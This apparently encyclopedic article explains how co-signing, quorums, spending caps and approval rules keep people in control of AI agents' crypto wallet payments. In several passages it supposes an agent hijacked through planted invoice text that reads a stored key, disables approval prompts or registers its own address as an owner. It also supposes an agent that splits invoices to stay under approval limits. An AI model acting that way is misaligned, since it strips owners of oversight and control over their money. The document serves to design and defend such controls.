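# Human co-signing and approval quorums for AI agent wallets

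## Keys, signatures and human authority over an agent's payments

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions on behalf of a person or an organisation. Some agents now make payments to buy data and computing time, settle invoices or trade. Some of them pay over blockchains, which are shared ledgers kept by a network of computers without a bank in the middle. To spend money there, an agent needs a wallet, the software, device or service that holds keys and signs instructions to pay. Some wallets require co-signing, which means that a transaction is valid only if a person's key signs it as well as the agent's. This rule may cover every payment or only those above a set amount, called the approval limit. Co-signing is meant to keep a person in charge of what the agent spends. How well it does this depends on what a signature is and what the person is actually doing when she signs.

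### Keys, signatures and finality

A private key is a very large secret number. A wallet uses it to compute a public key, then uses the public key to compute an address, which works like an account number. These computations are easy, but there is no practical way to reverse them.

To pay, the wallet writes out the transaction, reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash, and combines the hash with the private key to make a signature. In the scheme that ordinary Ethereum accounts use, the signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), where s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod n. Here z is the hash, d is the private key, k is a random number that the wallet uses once, r is a number derived from k, and n is a constant of the scheme. Only someone with d can produce a pair that fits z, but anyone with the public key can check it. The signature covers one exact message, so changing even one digit of the amount makes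 it invalid. It contains no information about who triggered the signing or why.

Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, calls this kind of authority a bearer asset. Like a banknote, it belongs in practice to whoever holds it. A company can narrow or cancel the password that one program uses with another, but a bare private key gives its holder everything at the address. Tacl, Koepp and colleagues (2026), in *ChainIT Transaction Truth*, list some of the people and programs that might be behind a valid signature: the owner, a former employee, a malicious insider, a compromised device, an AI agent acting outside its purpose. The blockchain record usually looks the same in every case. (They work for a company that sells payment controls, so they have a reason to stress the problem, but the technical point is not in dispute.)

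Mistakes are also permanent. The network collects transactions into blocks, and once it treats a block as final, nobody can remove a transaction without breaking the rules the network uses to agree on its ledger. There are no chargebacks, and although a recipient may choose to send money back and a token's issuer can sometimes freeze it, the payer controls neither. Algithami contrasts this with a faulty request to a weather service, which leaves the user with a wrong forecast. Agents make the problem worse because their outputs vary from run to run and text planted in a web page or an invoice can redirect them. Any human check has to come before the payment, because there may be no remedy afterwards.

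The money is often a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to keep at the value of an ordinary currency, usually the US dollar. Tacl and colleagues distinguish between the stablecoin, which is a liability of its issuer, the blockchain, which moves it, and the wallet, which is the point of control. The balances are recorded in a token contract, a program on the blockchain that tracks how much each address owns.

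### Where the keys live

The simplest wallet has one key and no rules. A smart account is a blockchain program that acts as a wallet and enforces rules about who must sign. It can recognise several keys and require a quorum, which is the minimum number of those keys that must sign. A 2-of-3 quorum requires any two of three keys. Algithami credits ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard for smart accounts, with separating the authority to transact from the ownership of a key.

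A person can keep her key on a hardware signer, a separate device that shows the transaction on its own screen and signs after she physically confirms it. Malicious software on her computer can send requests to the device but cannot give that confirmation. She may instead use a passkey, a key that a phone, computer or security key holds and uses after a fingerprint, face scan, PIN or touch. Most people know passkeys as a replacement for passwords, but a suitably built smart account can also accept a signature made with one. However, the payment details then usually appear in an ordinary app or browser, which an attacker may have altered.

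### One payment, from request to settlement

Suppose a small research firm has an agent that buys datasets, and a supplier asks for 400 dollars in a stablecoin. The firm's smart account has a 2-of-3 quorum, so two of its three keys must sign each payment. The agent holds one key, and two members of staff hold one each. *Human approval for AI agent actions*, a guide from the smart account maker Safe, describes this arrangement.

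1. The agent decides to pay. Its software writes a transaction that instructs the smart account to call the stablecoin's token contract and transfer 400 to the supplier's address.
2. The software computes the hash, signs it with the agent's key and sends the result to a queue, which is an ordinary web service off the blockchain. No money has moved.
3. A member of staff opens the wallet's interface, finds the payment in the queue, and signs the same hash with her own key.
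4. She or the agent submits the transaction and both signatures to the network. The smart account checks the signatures against its list of keys, counts two, and calls the token contract, which takes 400 from the firm's balance and adds it to the supplier's.
5. The network confirms the block, and the payment is soon beyond recall.

The agent cannot skip the third step, which takes the most time. Safe warns that collecting approvals can take minutes or hours. Confirmation alone does not complete the purchase. Tacl and colleagues point out that the supplier may want ordinary dollars and the conversion may fail, or a condition of the contract may remain unmet.

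Agents can also pay by signing an authorisation that another party, called a facilitator, submits for them. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies stablecoin payments made this way. The commerce protocol can specify the merchant, order, amount and facilitator, but the token contract enforces only the fields that the wallet signed. The paper calls this difference the authority gap.

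### Approval by key and approval by software

In the research firm's wallet, approval is key-enforced, meaning the agent cannot produce a valid transaction without a signature from one of the two staff. Approval can also be software-enforced, which may look the same to the person approving in everyday use. In that design, a program holds a key that is sufficient on its own, displays a request ("Pay 400 dollars to this supplier?") and signs after the person clicks to approve.

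A hidden instruction in an invoice might lead the agent to read the key from the file where the program stores it, or to edit the settings so that the approval request never appears. If only software enforces the approval, the resulting payment is as valid as any other, but if approval requires a second key, the attacker has only one of the two signatures needed. Safe says the main benefit of its arrangement is that convincing the agent is not enough to compromise the account. The attacker would also have to convince a person, which may or may not be hard.

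Some designs are hard to classify. A custodian, a company that keeps keys on its own servers, may promise to sign only after the customer approves. That check is still software, but it runs where the agent cannot reach it, so the customer is relying on the custodian's systems and staff. Multi-party computation splits a key into shares and requires a set number of them to sign, without assembling the whole key in one place. If signing always requires the share on the person's phone, her approval is key-enforced, even though the blockchain shows one ordinary signature. But if the vendor's servers hold enough shares to sign without her, her approval is only a software check. In a smart account, anyone who can change the list of keys can remove hers, so that power needs at least as much protection as the money.

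A smart account can reliably count signatures and compare amounts, but it cannot judge whether an invoice is genuine. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends enforcing hard limits, such as spending caps and lists of approved recipients, as close to the wallet as possible. It leaves questions of interpretation, such as whether an allowed supplier is also appropriate, to software off the blockchain, which can pass doubtful cases to a person. This seems right, but a rule about when to involve a person is only as secure as the system that runs it. If the software decides that a payment needs no human signature and the wallet accepts that decision, the person's key does not protect that payment.

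### Who must agree, and how many keys must sign

An organisation usually has its own rules about who may approve spending, and these may differ from the wallet's quorum. For example, a company's policy might require both the finance director and the head of operations to agree to any payment above 10,000 dollars, while its wallet has a 2-of-3 quorum with keys held by the agent and the two officers. Any two keys can move the money, but only the two officers' keys together satisfy the policy. If the agent signs with the finance director, the blockchain will accept a payment of 50,000 dollars that the head of operations has never seen.

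If the quorum is m and the agent controls a of the keys, a valid transaction needs at least m − a signatures from other keys. For the company's wallet that is 2 − 1 = 1. Raising the quorum to 3-of-3 gives 3 − 1 = 2, and since the only other keys belong to the finance director and the head of operations, both must sign. However, losing any one key would then lock the money, which is why Safe advises having more keys than the quorum needs. Adding a third officer's key and setting the quorum at 3-of-4 would remove that danger and still require two human signatures, but the finance director and the third officer could then approve a payment without the head of operations. Safe recommends quorums of 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 with the agent as one signer, which require one, two and four human signatures.

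The people who approve payments can even be entirely separate from those who sign them. Tacl and colleagues describe an organisation in which two officers must approve a transfer, while the wallet has a separate threshold among its infrastructure signers. If the officers hold no part of the key and the signers have no authority to approve anything, the officers' agreement produces no signature, and enough signers acting together could pay without it. A quorum is therefore poor evidence of who consented unless one also knows who holds each key and whether that person still has the job that justified holding it.

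### Four tests of meaningful authority

A co-signing rule can work as designed even when the person holding the second key has no real say. Philosophers have studied a similar problem under the name "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the aim as avoiding responsibility gaps, situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

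Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. They propose two necessary conditions. One, the tracking condition, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those had been different. For a wallet, this means the payment would have stopped if the supplier's address had belonged to a thief. A signer who would have signed either way does not help the wallet meet this condition.

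The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold her responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail with weapons when the programmers know the machine's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same failure could occur with a wallet. The developer might know which details the approval screen leaves out but regard the signer as responsible, while the signer accepts the role believing that the screen shows everything.

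Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from a more practical aim, the reduction of risk, and arrive at four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. From these accounts one can derive four tests for a human signature on an agent's payment:

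1. The signature is necessary.
2. Only the person can produce it.
3. The person sees what it authorises.
4. The person has the time, attention and freedom to refuse.

Necessity corresponds to causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A "reject" button is a pseudo-option if the agent can make the same payment another way.

Exclusive control of the key needs a separate test because a signature does not show who used the key. Sterz and colleagues can largely assume that the overseer's decisions are her own, but nobody can assume this with a bearer asset. If the person's key is on the laptop that the agent operates, the agent may be able to supply both signatures, and the ledger will then record a decision she never made as hers.

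Seeing what the signature authorises falls under what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, which requires only that the overseer know enough to achieve her purpose. For a payment, she would need to know at least the recipient, the amount, the token, and any lasting permission to spend that the signature grants. The screen may show less than the signature authorises, or, as with the authority gap, it may show terms that the signature does not enforce.

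The last test draws mainly on self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to choose any available course and follow it through. This includes staying attentive, and they note that a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. They also list time pressure as a threat to both knowledge and causal power. Freedom to refuse seems to affect how people understand their own part in events. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link to a drone crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. The study measured perceptions in a drone scenario, so it applies only indirectly to payments.

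None of the four tests checks for fitting intentions, so a signer who colludes with a thief can pass them all. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that motivating work could make good intentions more likely. The usual precaution for wallets is to require signatures from more than one person.

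Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account also implies that co-signing is only one way to keep control. They reject the view that a human must decide close to the moment of each action. A person who sets a spending limit, and understands what the agent might do within it, may be in control of payments she never sees. The four tests apply to the payments sent to her for approval.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, is more sceptical of human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and found that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. He also found that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems, creating a false sense of security and shifting blame to the front-line reviewer. Green later gave a practical reason in connection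 with decisions to ban Gmail accounts. He said the overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Co-signing has at least one advantage over the government oversight Green wrote about. An official who does nothing often lets the algorithm's output stand, whereas a signer who does nothing blocks the payment. But a blocked payment also holds up the agent's work, which gives her a reason to sign quickly, and her signature leaves a lasting record that makes her easy to blame. Sterz and colleagues consider the research on oversight mixed, and cite cases in which human operators caught a system's errors. Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system effectively before anyone relies on them to do so. A wallet's code and key storage can determine whether a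 signature is required and whether only the person can produce it, but not whether she reads what she signs or would ever refuse.

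## How wallets make a person's signature necessary

Wallets can make a payment wait for a person in several ways. A blockchain program can count signatures, a device the person holds can store the only key, or a company can hold part of a key and decline to use it until the person approves. The designs differ in who enforces the rule, who can change it, and which payments can bypass it. Most of the public evidence is the developers' own documentation, which describes how a product is meant to work but gives little information about how well it works in use.

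### Safe's setup for agents

Safe documents four setups for agents. In the first, the agent holds the account's only key. Safe discourages this 1-of-1 arrangement but says many projects choose it because it is simple. In the second, several agents sign one another's transactions, and in the third, an agent draws on a spending allowance. The fourth, which the research firm used, requires human approval. Safe rates it "Highest security, but not the fastest".

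The agent's software creates the smart account, listing its own address and those of two people as owners and setting a quorum of two. The account's program goes onto the blockchain only when the account executes its first transaction. Payments then follow the steps in the research firm's example, with the Safe Transaction Service as the queue. The person signs through Safe's web interface or mobile app, using the wallet that holds her key (Safe's guide uses MetaMask, a browser wallet). If her signature completes the quorum, she can execute the payment immediately.

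The smart account counts the signatures before it pays. According to the Safe Foundation, it also recomputes the hash from the submitted details, confirms that each signer is a current owner, and validates each signature. If any check fails, the whole transaction fails.

The program recomputes the hash, so nobody can attach a signature for one payment to another. It also requires signatures to be sorted by owner address so that it can reject duplicates, which prevents the agent from signing twice and counting as two owners. The checks do not depend on who submits the transaction, so someone who took over the queue could hide or misdescribe a payment but could not supply a missing signature.

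In Safe's example, the agent sets up the account that is supposed to restrain it. A manipulated agent could list a second address of its own in place of a colleague's. The staff should therefore check the owners and the quorum on the blockchain before they deposit any money.

### How many people a quorum requires

Suppose agents hold A keys, people hold H keys, and the quorum is T signatures. If every agent key signs, people must still add T − A signatures.

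- Agents alone can produce at most A signatures, so a person is needed only if A < T.
- People alone can produce at most H signatures, so they can spend without the agent only if H ≥ T.

A wallet that meets both conditions has A < T ≤ H, so people must hold more keys than agents do. Safe's guide says that the quorum "should be two more", presumably meaning two or more, so that at least one human approval is required. A quorum of two guarantees this with one agent key but not with two. Safe's multi-agent example is a 2-of-4 wallet with two agents and two people, so A = T = 2 and the agents can pay without human approval. Safe intends this, since the agents are supposed to check each other and the people are there to keep the account working. Raising the quorum to three would make one person's approval necessary, but T would then exceed H, and the people could not remove an agent unless one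 of the agents signed.

For Safe's three suggested quorums, each with one agent key, the conditions give these results:

| Quorum | People who must join the agent | Refusals needed to block its payment | Human keys left after one loss | Can those people spend without the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes, if all three sign |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Yes, if all five sign |

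Blocking a payment takes H − (T − A) + 1 refusals, because a payment stops only when too few people remain who are willing to sign. In the 2-of-3 wallet, if one staff member refuses, her colleague can still approve the payment.

Losing a human key matters most in a 2-of-3 wallet with two human keys and one agent key. The remaining person and the agent can still pay suppliers and replace the lost key together, but the person can do neither without the agent. If the agent's key is also lost, the money is locked. An attacker who controls the agent cannot spend without the person's signature, but the person cannot remove the agent's key alone. The smallest one-agent wallet that avoids this problem is a 2-of-4 with three human keys, which Safe does not list. If one human key is lost, the other two people can still reach the quorum without the agent.

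Theft has a different effect because A and H depend on who controls each key, regardless of how staff have labelled it. If the agent's software obtains one person's key, A rises from one to two. Two keys are enough to pay from a 2-of-3 wallet with no person involved, while a 3-of-5 wallet would still need one more signature and a 5-of-7 wallet three more.

### Changing the rules and going around them

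The owners of a Safe account can replace an owner or change the quorum. According to the Safe Foundation's documentation, this takes only the existing quorum, the same number of signatures as a payment. In a 2-of-3 wallet, the agent and one person can therefore lower the quorum to one. Signing such a request by mistake is worse than approving one bad payment, because the agent can then make every later payment without a co-signer.

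Modules are a second way around the quorum. A module is a separate blockchain program that the owners have allowed to execute transactions for the account without any check of owner signatures, which is why the Safe Foundation calls modules security-critical. Those transactions can change the list of owners unless the module's code prevents it.

Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury* shows the most relevant module. The owners approve transactions that enable the module, name the agent as a delegate, and set an allowance for one token. The agent can then sign transfers with its own key, and the module executes them as long as they fit within the allowance. The example code sets the allowance at 1 USDC (a dollar stablecoin) and resets it once a day, but the guide's closing sentence gives the daily limit as 10 USDC. The module enforces the amount in the signed transaction, so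 an owner who relied on that sentence would be wrong about what she had authorised.

An allowance is a reasonable way to delegate small payments, and a person agreed to it once, but it means a 3-of-5 quorum on the account's settings page doesn't show that every payment had three signatures. The owners can also install guards, programs that check a transaction before and after it executes and can stop it. Safe's technical reference lists separate functions for setting guards on ordinary transactions and on module transactions, so someone inspecting a wallet needs to check the owners, the quorum, the enabled modules and both kinds of guard.

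### Hardware signers that confirm every payment

Ledger, a French maker of hardware signers, sells a simpler arrangement in which the agent has no key. Ledger (2026) previewed its Agent Stack in June, after a private trial with more than 1,000 agents. The Block's *Ledger unveils hardware-backed Agent Stack to prevent rogue AI transactions* (2026) reported the launch in July. The open-source toolkit contains a command-line wallet, instructions that help coding agents add Ledger support to other software, and two tools for organisations, one of which handles wallets with quorums.

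An agent using the command-line wallet can read balances and past transactions without the device. To send money, the agent prepares the transaction and can preview the fee, and the program then passes the transaction to the device for the owner to confirm. This suits an agent that runs on the same computer as the wallet while the owner is present. For agents that run elsewhere, Ledger has since added Agent Intent, a queue where proposals, such as a weekly bitcoin purchase, wait until the owner has her device with her. Ledger says all these tools are in early development and may change.

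The device enforces the confirmation. On an ordinary one-key account, the blockchain checks only that the signature is valid, so the arrangement is secure only while the device holds the only copy of the key. The weak point is the recovery phrase, a list of words from which any compatible wallet can recreate the keys. Anyone who has the phrase can sign in ordinary software without confirmation. The owner must also trust Ledger, which writes the device's software.

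Ledger's *Building agent workflows* combines the hardware with a quorum. It recommends that, for real money, the agent only propose transactions to a Safe account whose owners are all Ledger devices. That makes A zero, so a 2-of-3 wallet needs two people where Safe's version needs one, and the agent contributes nothing towards a change of owners. The same tool lets developers generate signers from a stored secret for use on test networks, and anyone with the secret and an index number can sign as the corresponding owner. The list of owners shows such a signer only as an address, so if a developer mistakenly carried one over to a live account, the list would not show that it can sign without a device or a person.

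In March 2026 the payments company MoonPay added Ledger support to MoonPay Agents, a command-line wallet. MoonPay (2026) describes an agent that finds a better return on another blockchain, prepares a transfer of USDC there, and asks the user to sign. The user connects a Ledger device by USB and must confirm every swap, transfer between blockchains and ordinary payment on it. The company nevertheless says that agents can now trade "autonomously". It also claims that there is "no risk" of an agent hallucinating and misusing the funds. The design prevents unsigned payments from that account, but the user could still confirm a mistaken payment, and the design does not cover any other wallet the agent can use.

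Even when a device must confirm every signature, tokens can later leave the user's address without its confirmation. Many blockchain services ask the user to sign a standing permission that lets a program take tokens from her address. The device confirms that signature, but the program can then take tokens without further confirmation. If she knows the permission exists, she can limit or cancel it.

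### Passkeys as wallet keys

A passkey makes the same general kind of signature as an ordinary Ethereum account, but its keys are computed from a different elliptic curve. Ethereum accounts use the curve secp256k1, while phones and security keys commonly use P-256. A blockchain program can check P-256 signatures in its own code, but this takes 200,000 to 330,000 gas per signature, according to Avalanche's *ACP-204*. Gas is the unit these networks use to charge for computation.

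Beekhuizen, Erdoğan and Alpaslan (2025), in *EIP-7951*, specified a function built into Ethereum that does the same check for 6,900 gas. It has been live on the main network since an upgrade called Fusaka, according to a participant in the *EIP-7212* discussion of an earlier version. A smart account gives the function five numbers of 32 bytes each: the hash z, the two halves of the signature r and s, and the two coordinates of the public key Q. The function rejects numbers outside the allowed range and any Q that does not lie on the curve. It then computes

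R′ = (z·s⁻¹)G + (r·s⁻¹)Q

where G is a fixed public point on the curve and Q is the private key d multiplied by G. The signer made s = k⁻¹(z + r·d), as in the scheme for ordinary accounts. Substituting dG for Q gives R′ = s⁻¹(z + r·d)G, which is kG. The signer originally took r from the horizontal coordinate of kG, so the function accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of R′ matches r modulo n. It never needs d or k.

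With a passkey, the browser puts the payment's hash into a small record, and the device signs that record together with some data of its own. Because z is then not simply the payment's hash, the smart account has to check that the record contains the hash of the right payment. It also has to count owners rather than different signatures, because anyone who sees a valid signature (r, s) can compute a second valid one, (r, n − s). Beekhuizen and colleagues warn that the P-256 standard does not rule out such altered copies.

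This arithmetic does not show that a person took part in signing. A P-256 key may be stored in a phone's secure chip behind a fingerprint check, or in a file on the agent's server. Viem's *Passkeys & Other Keys*, part of the documentation for a programming library, gives an example of a 3-of-3 quorum for an account on Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. The quorum uses three types of key: an ordinary secp256k1 key, a P-256 key that software generates at random, and a P-256 key made with the browser's own cryptography functions. A program could produce all three signatures without any person. According to the documentation, a true passkey owner would prompt for approval, so including one in a 3-of-3 quorum would make a person necessary.

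The phone or security key enforces the touch, fingerprint or PIN check and records it as flags in the data it signs. A smart account can require those flags, but software with an ordinary P-256 key can set them too. The account's owners therefore need to know who enrolled each passkey and on what device.

Tempo's network checks passkey signatures itself, but Viem's *Configurable Accounts* describes its mixed-key accounts as experimental and not yet available on Tempo's main or test networks. In the design described in Viem's *Weighted Owners*, each owner has a weight, and a transaction is valid when the signers' combined weight reaches a required total. The same quorum conditions apply, with weights in place of keys. If the agent has weight 1, two people have weight 2 each, and the required total is 2, the agent cannot pay alone, and either person can still pay or remove the agent after the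 other loses her key. Safe's 2-of-3 wallet cannot do this. However, either person can also empty the weighted wallet alone.

Owners of a Tempo account can change the list of owners and the required total without changing the account's address, so a supplier or auditor who knows only the address would not notice. Adding a person's passkey does not by itself make her signature necessary. In one of Viem's examples, a single-owner account gains a passkey owner and goes from 1-of-1 to 1-of-2. The passkey is useful if the first key is lost, but whoever holds the first key can still pay alone. Tempo's specification also lets an account authorise access keys, which can spend up to a limit, and admin access keys, which manage other keys. An agent with a limited access key can pay without the quorum, and one with an admin key might be able to give itself more spending authority.

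### Split keys and Cobo's two signing groups

In a split-key wallet, the way the key shares are distributed determines who must agree to a transaction. Cobo, a digital-asset storage and security company, applies this to agents in its Agentic Wallet. MPost's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions* reports that one of the wallet's modes requires the user to co-authorise transactions. This suggests that no payment can go out in that mode without the share on the user's phone.

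According to Cobo's manual, when the agent creates the wallet, the agent's machine holds one key share and Cobo holds the other, and both must take part in every signature. When the owner later pairs the wallet with an app on her phone, the app creates a second group, in which her phone holds one share and Cobo the other. According to the manual, the first group signs any transaction the agent starts and the second signs transactions she starts herself, so her phone's share is not used for the agent's payments.

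Cobo's other pages don't fully match the manual. Its product page assigns "high-value approvals" to the group that includes the phone, which would make the owner's share necessary for the largest payments. Its developer documentation says that only the wallet's owner can approve a waiting payment and that her approval triggers execution, but not which shares then sign. If the manual, which is the most specific source, is correct, human approval in this wallet is software-enforced: Cobo's servers check the payment against the owner's rules, wait for her approval if the rules require it, and then contribute their share.

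A person's share is necessary only if every group of shares that can sign includes it. In Cobo's wallet, the agent and Cobo can sign together, and so can the phone and Cobo, so only Cobo's share is always necessary.

Cobo calls its design "a mathematical guarantee, not a software promise", which is fair for part of the design. In effect, the private key is a sum of random numbers, called shares, that the parties generate separately, and no share reveals the total on its own. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine has one share and still needs Cobo's cooperation. But the mathematics guarantees only that two shares are necessary. Cobo's software and staff determine whether Cobo's share waits for the owner's approval. If every payment the agent starts required the share on the owner's phone, her approval would be key-enforced, but the agent could then pay only when she and her phone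 were available.

Pairing determines who controls the rules. Cobo's *Introduction* says that before pairing, the agent owns the wallet and has no restrictions. After pairing, the owner sets the limits and the list of permitted recipients, and can freeze the agent from her phone. The agent then cannot change its own rules or approve its own requests. Cobo describes pairing as optional and useful to skip during testing. If a developer tests with a small balance and later adds real money without pairing, the wallet still needs two shares to sign, but no person checks what it signs.

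After pairing, payments within the terms of a task the owner has approved go through automatically, and those above her approval limit wait until she approves them. Cobo can also change what happens in practice, since its servers apply the rules. Cobo (2026) plans a custodial mode for fast, frequent payments, in which it would hold the keys and the user would rely entirely on its systems.

The owner can back up her phone's share to iCloud, Google Drive or an encrypted file, and Cobo says she can use the backup to recover the full private key without the company's help. Recovery protects her if Cobo closes or refuses to cooperate, but the recovered key is an ordinary private key with no spending rules. If she restores it on the computer where her agent runs, the agent may be able to pay without involving her or Cobo.

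## Which payments are sent to a person

An agent that buys data or computing time may make hundreds of payments a day, and few owners would want to sign them all. Most agent wallets therefore let the owner set rules for which payments need her signature. A rule can depend on the payment's size, its recipient, the task it is for, or the total spent over a period. Requiring signatures protects only the payments these rules select, however many signatures the wallet requires.

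### Approval limits

Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a day, totaling $1,110: 190 of $1 for database queries, 8 of $40 for datasets and 2 of $300 for computing time. With an approval limit of $25, its owner signs 10 payments a day, worth $920 or 83% of the total. With a limit of $100, she signs only the two $300 payments, worth $600 or 54%.

Approval limits work well here because a few payments make up most of the value. If the agent spent the same $1,110 in 200 equal payments of $5.55, the approver would receive none of them under a $25 limit and all 200 under a $5 limit.

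These percentages describe an ordinary day. An attacker who has redirected the agent can choose the amounts, and under a $25 limit he would send payments of exactly $25. At the usual 200 payments a day, he could take $5,000 a day without triggering a request for a signature. At one payment a minute, he could take $36,000 a day, if the wallet held that much. A $100 limit would quadruple these amounts. If signatures take hours, even an agent that nobody has attacked might split a $40 invoice into two $20 payments to avoid needing one and finish its task sooner.

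### Cumulative caps

The remedy is a cumulative cap, which limits how much an agent may spend without a person's signature over a period such as a day. On an ordinary day the agent spends $190 unsigned under the $25 limit and $510 under the $100 limit, so daily caps of $200 and $600 are slightly above its ordinary spending.

| Approval limit | Payments she signs per day | Value she signs | Ordinary unsigned spending per day | Daily cap on unsigned spending | Most that can leave unsigned in three days |
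|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 10 | $920 (83%) | $190 | $200 | $600 |
| $100 | 2 | $600 (54%) | $510 | $600 | $1,800 |

The last column shows the loss if misuse goes unnoticed for three days and uses the whole cap each day. Under the stricter pair of rules, the owner signs eight more times a day and the worst-case loss is $1,200 lower. The agent also has less room for extra spending, since eleven more database queries than usual would take it over its $200 cap.

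A cap without an approval limit still bounds the loss, but which payments a person sees depends on the order in which they arrive. Safe's allowance for agents is a cap of this kind. According to Safe's *Set up and use spending limits*, any transfer larger than the remaining allowance needs the account's usual quorum. If the example agent has an allowance of $600 a day and the small payments come first, only the two $300 payments need signatures. If the $300 payments come first, they use up the allowance without review, although they most need checking, and the other 198 payments all go to the signers.

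### How wallets count

Products differ in which payments they count toward a "daily limit". In Safe's design, payments signed by the quorum bypass the allowance, so it limits only unsigned spending, as in the table. Cobo describes its daily limit as the total across all transactions, which presumably includes those the owner has approved. If so, she would have to set it to at least $1,110 to cover an ordinary day's work. An attacker who kept every payment under $25 could spend all of that unsigned, and the worst case over three days would be $3,330 instead of $600.

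Wallets also differ in what happens at the cap. According to Cobo's *Pact policies and completion conditions*, a rule can send a single payment to the owner for approval because of its size, but limits on rolling totals over an hour, a day, a week or a month can only refuse it. Refusal takes priority over approval. In one of Cobo's sample policies, payments above $100 need approval, but the wallet refuses any payment above $110 and any that would bring the total for 24 hours above $500 or ten transactions. The owner would be asked to approve only payments between $100 and $110. The wallet would refuse both of the example agent's $300 payments and any payment after its tenth of the day.

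In other wallets, reaching the cap triggers a request for approval. human.tech's *Policy Controls*, for a command-line agent wallet, suggests starting with a cap of $50 a day for real money and requiring approval for any payment that would push the day's total higher. For the example agent, that would mean at least 150 requests a day. MetaMask has a similar rule for agent wallets whose keys it keeps on its own servers. Its *Outflow policy* says the total covers every transaction in the past 24 hours, so one approved payment of $300 would apparently use up a $200 limit, and each $1 query after it would need approval until the owner raised the limit. The total can also overstate spending, since swapping 10 USDC for ether and then the ether for another dollar token counts as $20. But the total excludes signed permissions to take tokens, so an agent could sign away more than its limit without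 adding to it.

Some caps reset at fixed times, so an attacker could spend $200 just before the reset and another $200 just after it. Three days of misuse that began in the middle of a period would touch four periods, and the worst cases in the table would then be $800 and $2,400. A rolling window avoids this by adding up the previous 24 hours of spending at every payment. MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* describes another option, an allowance that builds up continuously. Its example starts at 10 USDC and grows by 0.1 USDC a second to a maximum of 100, which takes 15 minutes. An attacker could not take a full day's allowance the moment it resets, but could still take whatever the agent had left unspent.

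An agent may submit many payments at once. If the wallet checks each one against the same running total before adding any of them, together they can exceed the cap. Cobo's *What is a pact* says its system reserves the amount as it makes the check, which prevents this. MetaMask describes adding a payment to the total only after submitting it, which could let simultaneous payments exceed the cap unless its service handles requests one at a time.

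### Permitted recipients and contracts

A list of permitted recipients can reduce losses below the cap. If the example wallet could pay only its database, dataset and computing suppliers without a signature, an attacker would gain nothing from the $200 a day unless he controlled one of those suppliers or had got his own address onto the list. Lists suit agents that repeatedly pay the same few parties. An agent that often buys from new sellers has to send the owner a request for each one, or the purchase fails.

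Cobo refuses any operation that no policy explicitly covers. MetaMask's stricter setting, Guard Mode, holds a payment outside the lists until the owner approves it, according to MetaMask's *Trading modes*. The looser setting, Beast Mode, drops both the lists and the daily limit and asks for approval only when a scan flags a transaction as malicious or risky. Safe's spending limits do not restrict recipients, so the cap is the only protection for money spent under them.

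Permission to use a contract is harder to judge than permission to pay an address. An exchange contract, for example, may accept instructions that specify both the amount to swap and the address that receives the proceeds. Cobo lets owners write rules about these details. Its sample rule for an exchange checks the amount but not the recipient, although it could check both. An agent under that rule might use an approved exchange to send the proceeds to a stranger.

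### Notices and delays

A wallet can notify the owner or delay a payment as a middle course between letting it through and holding it for a signature. A notice cannot recover money already sent, but it can help the owner discover misuse sooner. If it leads the owner to stop the agent after one day instead of three, the most the agent can send without a signature under the stricter rules falls from $600 to $200.

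A delayed payment goes through after a set time unless a person cancels it. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), an essay mostly about running AI models privately, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that malicious activity can happen too quickly for monitoring to catch it. He says critical actions should also have a sandbox, a mandatory confirmation or a time delay.

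Under co-signing, a signer who does nothing blocks the payment, and Cobo's approval requests expire if the owner does not respond in time. Under a delay, a payment goes through unless someone stops it. Suppose the eight $40 payments wait 24 hours and the owner is away for three days. The payments requested in the first two days, normally worth $640, will have gone through by the time she returns. To give her a chance to stop every payment, the delay must be longer than her longest gap between checks. A delay also keeps the supplier waiting, which may be acceptable for a monthly bill but defeats the purpose of buying a database query.

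Delays seem better suited to rule changes, which are rarer and seldom urgent. Buterin would let a person override the AI model's refusal, but only with much more friction, a time delay, or both. MetaMask makes loosening the rules harder than tightening them, which makes sense because loosening is seldom urgent. Its setup guide says that switching to Beast Mode needs the owner's approval, whereas switching back to Guard Mode takes effect immediately.

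### Approving a whole task in advance

With Cobo's Pact, a person decides on the task instead of on each payment. The agent submits a proposal that states what it intends to do, its plan for doing it, the rules its payments must obey, and the conditions that end the arrangement. The owner can approve the proposal, reject it or edit its terms. If she approves, the agent receives a software credential that works only for that task. Cobo's *Pacts* says that the credential stops working as soon as the Pact ends. The Pact ends when the agent reaches any one of the agreed limits on the number of payments, total spending or time, unless the owner revokes it earlier.

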